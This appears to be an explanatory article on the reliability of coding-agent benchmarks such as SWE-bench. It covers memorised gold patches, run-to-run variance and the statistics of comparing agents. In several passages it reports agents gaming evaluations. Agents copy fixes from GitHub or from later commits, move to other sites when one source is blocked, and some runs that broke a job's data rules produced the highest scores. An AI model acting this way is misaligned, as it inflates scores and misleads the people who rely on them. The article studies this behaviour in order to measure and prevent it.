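Ganhotra proposes requiring leaderboards to report a second score that leaves out the broken tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, this score would cover 482 tasks according to the engineers' judgments, or 531 according to the agent-assisted review. OpenAI could calculate it for any model it has tested, but nobody else can do so from OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI published its totals without identifying the tasks it had judged broken.

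## Answers that leak into training or stay within the agent's reach

GPT-5.2 learned about Django's `edit_only` parameter from project history in its training data. Another agent could have found it during the trial by looking up the finished code. Either way, the agent passes without working out the answer. Contamination and answer retrieval need different remedies because an evaluator can often stop an agent from looking up an answer but can't remove that answer from the model's training data. A model older than a task can't have trained on it, but may still be able to look up the solution.

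### What models remember

OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to try different prompts and adapt to the replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the reply added, on a scale from none to strong. Because GPT-5 could easily give away the answer in its prompts, a second judge checked the strong cases for such hints. People then read the examples that OpenAI published.

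Each of the three models reproduced the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. For the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern and the exact line numbers of the change when given only the task's ID. Its pattern began with `^`, as in the gold patch, whereas the fix proposed in the bug report used `\A`, so the model almost certainly recalled the patch itself rather than deriving it from a memorized bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library.

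OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model recalled, but it found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reproduced SWE-bench's gold patches far more often than comparable code from outside the suite. This suggests that the models remember the suite's own material especially well, not just popular code in general.

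### How much memory adds to a score

A model that can recite a fix might have found it without remembering it. The report of the username bug includes a working solution, so Gemini's memory of the patch probably gives it no advantage on that task. The probe also uses 15 turns to try to draw the answer out of the model, which doesn't happen in a real trial. But a model that can't recite a patch may still remember which file to change, which can help. Measuring how much contamination inflates a score would require knowing what the same model would have scored without the memory, and no probe measures that.

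The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on a suite of 500, which gives a rough idea of how much memory raised its score. If memory explains all of them, it added those 6.2 points plus whatever it contributed on ordinary tasks. But some of the 31 may be lucky guesses or tasks that the engineers misjudged, so the real effect could be smaller or larger than 6.2 points.

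Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect. They first tested recall by showing models a bug report piece by piece, without the code, while experts checked the models' responses for correct details that had not yet been shown. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. They then disguised the tasks, keeping the bug and the hidden tests the same. They reworded the bug reports, renamed the projects' files, functions and classes, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote some of the code without changing its behavior. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

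Scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the three models that attempted the whole suite. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. Renaming alone accounted for most of the drop, 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered scores by two points at most. The drops are far smaller than the recall figures, as one would expect if models could solve many of the tasks they remember even without that memory.

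Even these drops probably overstate the effect of leaked answers. Knowing where Django keeps its database code is different from knowing the fix, and an experienced Django developer would have the same advantage. On one Django task, the disguise raised the number of actions from 37 to 217, yet the agent submitted the same patch. In the two models examined, more than 80% of the extra actions went to navigating the code. Each trial had a limit of 250 actions, so the extra searching may have caused failures on some tasks the agent could otherwise have solved.

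Chen and colleagues argue that the disguise doesn't make tasks inherently harder, because GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 newer tasks (17.27%) both with and without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes when tasks were disguised. A proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five successes, which chance could easily hide. The experiment shows that familiarity with a project raises scores, but not how much of the gain comes from remembered fixes.

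### Looking up the fix during the trial

In Cursor's study of answer retrieval, a model audited 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 attempting SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. The auditing model saw each task and everything the agent did, but not whether the trial had passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of the successful trials, the agent retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. In 57% of all the transcripts, the agent found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in later commits that were still in the container.

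Cursor then ran the models again in a stricter setting. It removed the project's history before the agent started and blocked network access except to an approved list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The score of the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

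Retrieval, like recall, is much more common than the score inflation it causes. The agent retrieved the fix for 63% of the tasks it solved, but its score was only 14.1 points lower under the strict conditions. A score of 87.1% is about 637 solved tasks, and the agent retrieved the fix for about 400 of them. If it had been unable to solve any of those 400 alone, its strict score would have been near 32%. It actually solved about 534 tasks under the strict conditions, so it must have solved at least 200 of the 400 without looking up the answer, and probably more.

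In work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues similarly found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 points of its original score, close to Cursor's figure for Opus 4.8.

Dan and colleagues report that SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the suite, blocks a list of code-hosting sites, hides leftover test files and rewords 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers in both directions, so most of the 186 must be due to the blocking. The net loss is 171 tasks. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, that is about 23 points, slightly more than Composer 2.5 lost.

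Cursor has interests on both sides of this result. It sells Composer in competition with the models it tested, and the study recommends private suites such as its own CursorBench. But it also reported that its own model gained the most from open access, which makes the finding easier to believe. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a suite covering several programming languages, Composer was ninth of 18 model configurations under standard conditions and last under strict ones. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* points out that such loopholes effectively penalize the models that keep to the intent of the instructions. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

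Agents sometimes search for an existing fix because they can tell from the environment that the bug is old. In one of Cursor's trials, the container held a version of a program from after the bug was fixed, so the agent couldn't reproduce it. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent found a public copy of the suite itself, including the hidden tests and gold patches.

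Sometimes the task description contains the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 screening in which 32.67% of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench involved a solution leaked this way, for example in a maintainer's comment. The remedy is to edit the description, as Dan and colleagues did for 18 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Using newer tasks or restricting network access wouldn't help, because the agent is allowed to read the description.

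### Why the measured effects differ

An earlier search for the same behavior found almost none. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* on old transcripts from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different body from CAIS. They call answer retrieval "solution contamination", though it doesn't involve training data. Across five models with internet access on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, CAISI found only two successes that came from looking up newer code, both by OpenAI's o3. CAISI treats this rate, about 0.1% of the transcripts, as a lower bound.

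The evidence is mixed for Jain's explanation that newer models are better at finding answers. It fits the Claude models in Cursor's study, but the GPT models showed no such rise. It also fits poorly with a later result from Dan and colleagues. When they left the network open for Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, it downloaded the task's own repository in only 25 of 642 trials.

Prompts and harnesses also matter. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-bench Pro with the internet off, once with the public containers and once after removing everything later than the task's starting point, but nothing earlier, from the project's history. The table shows some of their results beside Cursor's.

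| Source | Model | Score with access | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Jain | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% |

Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points in Gupta and colleagues' study but less than one in Cursor's, even though Cursor blocked more routes to the answer. Gupta and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their harness or prompt probably led the model to inspect the history more often. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that attempts to find the fix increased when Cursor told a model to keep working without stopping.

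Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by telling four Qwen models to consult the project's history before editing. With the public containers, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%, compared with 49.7% when the later history was removed. Because the instruction is reasonable advice for real work, a harness developer could add it and mistake the 15-point gain for an improvement in the agent.

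Other suites had the same fault. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed the later history from 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks and ran eight models before and after. No model's score rose, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by eight points, though each figure comes from a single run. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their containers. Cursor used older containers, so part of its gap reflects a leak that the current ones should no longer have.

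### Keeping answers out of the training data

Keeping tasks private protects against contamination as long as they stay private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and compares its tasks with 93 public datasets to catch accidental overlap. If the code is private too, as in the tasks that Deng and colleagues took from startups, the agent can't find the fix on the web either, so the evaluator can let it work normally with network access. This is one reason Cursor prefers tasks from its own codebase.

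However, a private suite may keep faulty reference solutions for years because outsiders can't check them. Kim could find four failing ones in DeepSWE only because Datacurve had published its solutions. Running a company's model on a private task also usually means sending the task to that company's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the company not to train on it.

New tasks are easier for outsiders to check, but they protect against leaks only for a while. DeepSWE's tasks had no public solutions before its release, but the reference solutions are now online and later models may train on them. Suites that add tasks every month avoid this, but their scores from different months then come from different tasks. Chen and colleagues add that such suites are small and cover only some kinds of issue. An evaluator also has to know when the model's training data ends. *Harness or Model?* (2026),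 which combines private tasks, new tasks and marker strings, checks for changes in the models it tests because providers sometimes release a new version under an old name.

A marker string, or canary string, is a unique piece of text that a suite's developer puts in its files. Companies that train models can search their data for the string and delete any document containing it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind and password protection for published datasets. The method works only if companies apply the filter, which outsiders can't easily verify, and if people who copy the files leave the string in. It also does little for mined tasks. The username fix, for example, is in Django's own repository, which has no marker, and a company that wants its model to work well with Django code has good reason to train on that repository.

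### Closing the network and the history

When one source of answers is blocked, agents often turn to another. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, noticed that the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training had jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, ahead of much larger models, while its scores on other suites had not jumped. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to fixes left in the project history. Reinforcement learning was rewarding the model for passing the tests, so looking up answers could quickly become a habit. After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked on GitHub, and when it blocked GitHub, they tried other sites. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) likewise concludes that blocking only the web or only the history is not enough, because the same fix can be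 found through either.

Strict isolation can also remove legitimate help. A developer fixing a real bug might read a library's documentation, follow a link in the bug report or look at old commits to see why the code is written as it is. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) says that its ban on web access hides some of the context in bug reports, but that leaked answers are the greater risk. Cursor's strict setting removed the old commits along with the new ones, so some of the score drops it measured may come from losing legitimate help. This effect is probably small for Opus 4.6, which lost less than a point under the same restrictions. Newer models might use documentation more, and Cursor's study can't separate the effect of losing it from the effect of no longer being able to look up answers.

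The strict scores may still include some retrieved answers, which would make them too high. The package sites that Cursor left open may carry later versions of the projects in its tasks, and both CAISI and Poolside caught agents looking for newer code in such places. Dan and colleagues avoid this by allowing a connection only to the model itself. CAISI has also decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline, since agents in them used the internet mostly to install packages, which evaluators can do beforehand.

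For mined bug fixes, the best compromise is probably to block network access, install every dependency in advance and keep the commit history only up to the task's starting point. This doesn't work for every suite, because some Terminal-Bench tasks require a download. In one of those tasks, GPT-5.4 searched the web for a video game's solution, which it was supposed to extract from a video.

A suite's documentation should specify whether agents have internet access. CAISI learned from other people's transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, because the documentation didn't clearly specify which was right.

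### Telling agents the rules and reading the transcripts

When the network has to stay open, an evaluator can forbid agents to look up solutions. After Poolside added such a rule to its SWE-bench Pro prompts, its most affected model looked up solutions less often but did not stop. The rule at least makes clear what counts as cheating. But an unenforced rule lowers the scores of the models that obey it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating only rules that the evaluator will enforce.

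Enforcing a rule requires reading transcripts, usually with a model because there are so many. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing model a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to flag and what not to flag. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they also had the intended solution. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models, began with criteria that flagged too much, and had people confirm the successful cases. Jain doesn't report how often Cursor's auditor was wrong, so the 63% is less certain than the change in scores, which doesn't depend on the auditor.

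Some cases are hard even for people to judge. On a Terminal-Bench graphics task, an agent found a similar, well-known program on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a central skill in software engineering. They also warn that a model reviewer catches only the kinds of retrieval it has been told about, so people have to keep reading samples.

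Counting how often agents retrieve a fix doesn't measure how much retrieval raises their scores, because the count misses agents that learned the answer from a neighboring commit and includes agents that would have solved the task anyway. Gupta and colleagues counted the successful trials in which an agent had opened the exact commit containing the fix. For GPT-5.4, these made up 5.3% of the suite, but removing the later commit history lowered its score by 3.3 points. For Opus 4.6, they made up 4.7%, and its score fell by 6.9 points.

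This matters when an evaluator decides how to score a trial in which the agent looked up the answer. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* marks a successful trial as failed if the agent inspected the project's history when it should not have. This rule is simple and discourages the behavior, but it can penalize an agent for reading a harmless old commit and can greatly underestimate ability. In Cursor's study, failing every success that used a retrieved fix would have given Opus 4.8 a score of about 32%, although it could solve 73% of the tasks without access to the fixes. To measure what a model can do, it's better to block the source and rerun those tasks.

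## How much scores vary by chance and how many runs are needed

Even with sound tasks, accurate grading and no leaked answers, an agent's score changes from one run to the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054. A lead of 0.300 on a single task accounted for all of it. When each configuration ran three more times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two tied on that task.

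### Ten runs of the same agent

Most published scores come from one run, which can be misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the source of the earlier comparison between nano-agent and R2E-Gym, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested each model and harness at two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. This gave twelve configurations, and they ran each one ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. Within a configuration, the best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst.

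The table shows the average of ten runs and, after the ±, the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a single run falls from that average.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
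| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs overstates how much two runs usually differ, because that gap widens as more runs are added. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in this study, two runs differ by about 1.7 points on average. That is still close to the gains of 2 or 3 points that many papers report as progress.

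Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six agents. At that setting the model always picks the most likely next token, but runs can still differ because servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so a team that used it to get steadier scores would have measured a much worse agent.

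These models are weaker than today's best, but newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications that keep changing, ran several recent models three times each. The average grades of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's grade varied by about 0.025 between runs, so we can't tell from their order on the leaderboard which is better. Claude Fable 5 varied by only 0.004, although three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

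### How one early word can change the result

Bjarnason and colleagues traced two trials in which Qwen3-32B attempted the same Django task at temperature 0. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages that Django's Paginator class creates from a long list. The model's reasoning was identical in both trials for 93 tokens, but then one trial continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

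In the first trial, the agent then searched a single file. It found the right class but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the trial failed. In the second trial, the agent searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and put the method in the right place.

A small early difference between two trials can grow because the model reads its own earlier words and the output of its commands before each new step. When DeepSWE-preview ran in nano-agent, two trials typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

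The example shows that a pass or a fail can depend on choices that have nothing to do with understanding the bug. But one pair of trials can't prove that the choice of "search" or "check" caused the failure, since either trial could have gone wrong later. Trials that diverge can also end up with the same fix, as Systems A and B did on the username bug.

### What several attempts say about an agent

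From repeated trials, a team can estimate pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, the chances of success on one attempt, on at least one of k, and on all k. Suppose an agent makes n trials at a task and c of them succeed. The estimate of pass@1 is c/n. For the other two, imagine picking k of the n trials at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to do that, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

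Pass@k is one minus the share of groups of k trials that contain only failures, and pass^k is the share that contain only successes. If 6 of 10 trials succeed and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups of three trials. Four contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%. The suite's score on each metric is the average over all tasks.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave the pass@k formula in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) and warned against a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n trials. This estimate is too low on average. For example, if an agent solves a task half the time, its true pass@5 is 97%, but the estimate from only one trial is either 0% or 100%, which averages 50%.

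*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, for customer-service agents, which should handle the same request correctly every time. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

Coding agents show similar gaps. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be below 1%. If luck played no part, all three figures would be 34.4%. The measured values lie between these extremes, so the agent reliably solves or fails some tasks and gets mixed results on many others.

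A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A suite's hidden tests show this, but a developer fixing a new bug doesn't have them. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with an early OpenAI coding model that solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of problems. When the researchers submitted only the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability, it passed for 44.5%. For an agent that works unattended, pass^k is more relevant than pass@k.

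### Luck in the trials and luck in the choice of tasks

Repeating a run shows how much an agent's score varies by chance on the same tasks, but not whether the suite happens to contain tasks that suit the agent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a suite's questions as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible questions, and divides the uncertainty in a score into the part due to which questions were sampled and the part due to chance in answering them.

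In an imaginary suite of 500 tasks, an agent always solves 250 and solves each of the other 250 half the time, so its average score is 75%. Only the second 250 make its score vary between runs. The number of those it solves varies like the number of heads in 250 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 7.9 tasks, or 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose someone assembles another 500 tasks from the same source. This suite might have 260 reliable tasks and 240 uncertain ones, and the agent's average on it would be 76%. Across many such suites, the average varies with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Combining this with the run-to-run variation, by adding the squares and taking the square root, gives a total standard deviation of 1.9 points. The usual binomial formula for a percentage, √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), gives the same figure directly.

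If a team ran this agent twice on the original suite, believing that the second run was a new version, it would see a gain or loss of 2 points or more about 40% of the time. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives 37%.) More runs would shrink only the uncertainty from the trials:

| Runs averaged | From luck in the trials | From the choice of tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |
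| 4 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

A team that cares only about these 500 tasks, for example because they are its own regression suite, needs only the column for luck in the trials. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the agent will do on other tasks, so they need the combined figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its margins of error on luck in the trials alone.

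Another common mistake is to treat every trial as independent evidence. Ten runs of the imaginary suite produce 5,000 trials, and applying the binomial formula to all of them gives an uncertainty of 0.6 points, half the correct 1.2. This figure is too small because ten attempts at one task provide a lot of information about that task but very little about others. Miller warns against pooling trials this way, but *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes a formula that does it.

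Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to separate the difficulty of tasks from the inconsistency of an agent. The ICC is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance. An ICC of 1 means the agent always gets the same result on the same task, and an ICC near 0 means knowing the task barely helps predict the result. They measured it on general research and reasoning questions, with 64 trials for most of them. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30, so about 70% of the variation in its results was chance variation between trials of the same question.

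Figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* imply that the intraclass correlation (ICC) on coding tasks is roughly 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym and about 0.75 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. These estimates agree with the agents' pass^5 figures. Devstral-2, for example, solved 49.1% of tasks in all five runs.

A gain in accuracy can be trustworthy even if the ICC doesn't rise, contrary to what Mustahsan and colleagues say. An agent that solved every task in the imaginary suite 90% of the time would be better than the original agent, but its ICC would be 0, compared with the original's 0.33. The ICC describes how an agent's failures are distributed, and a team should read it alongside the score.

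Miller uses the same division of the variance to give another reason not to lower the temperature just to steady the results. At temperature 0, a model always gets a question right if it would otherwise give the correct one-word answer 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would do so 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within each question but makes scores differ more between questions. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the part of the variance that repetition can't remove.

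### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, a team can subtract their results task by task. An easy selection of tasks helps both agents, so its effect largely cancels. Miller writes the saving as a formula:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the same tasks are easy or hard for both agents. A second agent might also solve the 250 reliable tasks every time but solve the others 54% of the time, for an average of 77%. The table shows the standard error of the 2-point gap between the two agents.

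| Runs of each agent | Scores treated as unrelated | Results paired by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |

Pairing removes nearly all the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and repeating the trials reduces the uncertainty from luck. A gap usually counts as statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. A 2-point gap meets that standard only in the bottom right cell of the table.

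Wang found the same pattern in real results from SWE-bench Verified, comparing two versions of a model that started from the same point but were trained differently. The gap between them was indistinguishable from chance when Wang treated their scores as unrelated. It was 1.7 times its standard error when Wang paired the scores by task, and 3.5 times when Wang also averaged each task's results over five successive stages of training.

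Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only two published scores. If each agent was run once, the standard error of the paired difference between their scores is usually about the same as the standard error of a single score. The next table applies this rule to agents that solve about 75% of the tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | Smallest significant gap between single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 9.0 points |
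| DeepSWE | 113 | 8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.8 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (public) | 731 | 3.1 points |

A team that has the results for each task can do better with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solves. If one agent alone solves b tasks and the other alone solves c, the gap is significant when |b − c| is greater than about 1.96 × √(b + c).

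*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact version of this test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other didn't. Among the top thirty, neighboring entries typically disagreed on 61 tasks. With that many disagreements, two entries would need to be about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, apart for the difference to be statistically significant. The typical gap was one task, and none of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly.

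Entries further apart on the leaderboard are easier to distinguish. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly at the usual 5% level. But 435 comparisons between equally good agents would produce about 22 false alarms, and only 41 pairs still differed significantly after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues also point out that two agents with no significant difference may still not be equal, because 500 tasks may be too few to reveal a real difference.

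Dropping the tasks that all the leaders solve doesn't help distinguish neighboring agents. When Liu and colleagues scored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty solved, the spread in scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighboring pair differed significantly under McNemar's test. The test already excludes tasks on which both agents have the same result.

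### Related tasks

All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. Tasks from the same project often aren't, because an agent whose model has learned Django's code well has an advantage on every Django task. *SWE-ABS* (2026) counts 231 Django tasks and 75 SymPy tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, so these two projects make up 61% of the suite.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the sum of these terms is positive and the margin of error grows. On one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

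In SWE-bench Verified, a correlation of just 0.02 between results on tasks from the same project would nearly double the standard error of a 75% score, from 1.9 to 3.7 percentage points. The larger error applies when the score is used to claim how well an agent works on software projects in general. Nobody can estimate that correlation well, because the benchmark covers only 12 projects and one of them supplies almost half the tasks.

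*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) gave every project equal weight. The top entry then scored 78.0%, with a 95% interval from 69.4% to 84.6%, and most of the top ten could not be definitively ranked. The interval is wide partly because the suite's only task from Flask, another web framework, counts as much as all 231 Django tasks combined. DeepSWE largely avoids this problem because its 113 tasks come from 91 repositories.

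### How many runs to make

Before paying for repeated runs, a team has to decide how small a gain it needs to detect. The power of an experiment is the chance that it detects a real gain of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing one such gain in five. For two agents whose scores vary by σ between runs, the number of runs needed to detect a gain of Δ is:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

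The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With the median spread of 1.5 points from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, and 500 tasks per run, the formula gives:

| Gain to detect | Runs per agent | Trials for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 |

Confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. At a dollar a trial, confirming a 1-point gain would cost $36,000. The number of runs depends just as strongly on the spread of scores between runs. Confirming a 1-point gain takes 8 runs per agent with the smallest spread in the study, 0.7 points, and 51 with the largest, 1.8 points.

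With as few as two runs, a team can estimate how much its agent's score varies by chance. If d of N tasks pass in one run and fail in the other, the standard deviation of the agent's score is about √(d/2) / N. Two runs of the imaginary agent would differ on about 125 of 500 tasks, which gives the correct 1.6 points. Wang shows that estimates from individual tasks are far more precise than estimates from the overall scores of a few runs.

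A team that makes too few runs will miss some real gains and overestimate the ones it finds. Suppose that a change truly adds 1 point, the spread is 1.5 points, and the team runs each version once. A gap has to exceed 4.2 points to count as significant, so any significant improvement the team finds will be more than four times the true gain.

The figures of 9 and 36 runs cover only luck in the trials. They tell a team how to find out which agent is better on these 500 tasks. Miller's formula for the smallest detectable gain also includes the choice of tasks:

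smallest detectable gain = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per task for agents A and B. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to chance within a task, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, going from one trial per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Because ω² doesn't depend on the number of trials, the smallest detectable gain would still be 6.6 points with unlimited trials.

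With the same ω² and 500 tasks, the floor is 4.2 points, so no number of runs would show that a 2-point gain extends to other tasks. But Miller assumed this value of ω², and it should be much smaller for two similar agents. In Wang's training comparison, the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much uncertainty as luck in the trials. Nine runs may therefore be enough to judge a reworded prompt but too few to show that one company's model is generally better than another's.

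If trials are the main expense, adding tasks is better than repeating them. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, 400 trials spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than the same number spread over 10. But a good new task can take a person forty hours to make, while another trial takes only computing time. Most teams should therefore run every task they have and then repeat the whole suite. Repetition can't fix systematic errors, such as a strict test that rejects the same correct approach every time or a memory limit that keeps stopping the same installation.

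Some leaderboards now require repeated trials. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five per task, and DeepSWE uses four. Four trials on each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks can reliably detect a gap of about 6.6 points if the results vary by chance as much as those in the imaginary suite. That is enough to distinguish a strong model from a mediocre one, but probably not to distinguish the top two models. A team deciding whether to ship a small change may reasonably accept weaker evidence than a leaderboard's organizers should.

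Teams that test agents on a single job of their own need even more repetition, because they have no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times, and results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six pairings. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

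It was still worth doing three runs, because the best of three was reliably a better program than the result of a single run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first had to discard the runs that broke the job's rules about which data to use. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke these rules, but they included the seven highest scores.

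## What a passing score says about real programming work

A team can't infer from an agent's SWE-bench Verified score how much of the team's own programming the agent could do, even if the agent solves 80% of the tasks, the tests are fair and no answers have leaked. The team's jobs may be longer and vaguer than the suite's tasks, and its reviewers may reject code that passes the suite's tests.

### Small fixes in well-known projects

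The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the project. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compared these estimates with the size of the official fixes.

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
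| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Under 1% (three tasks) | – |

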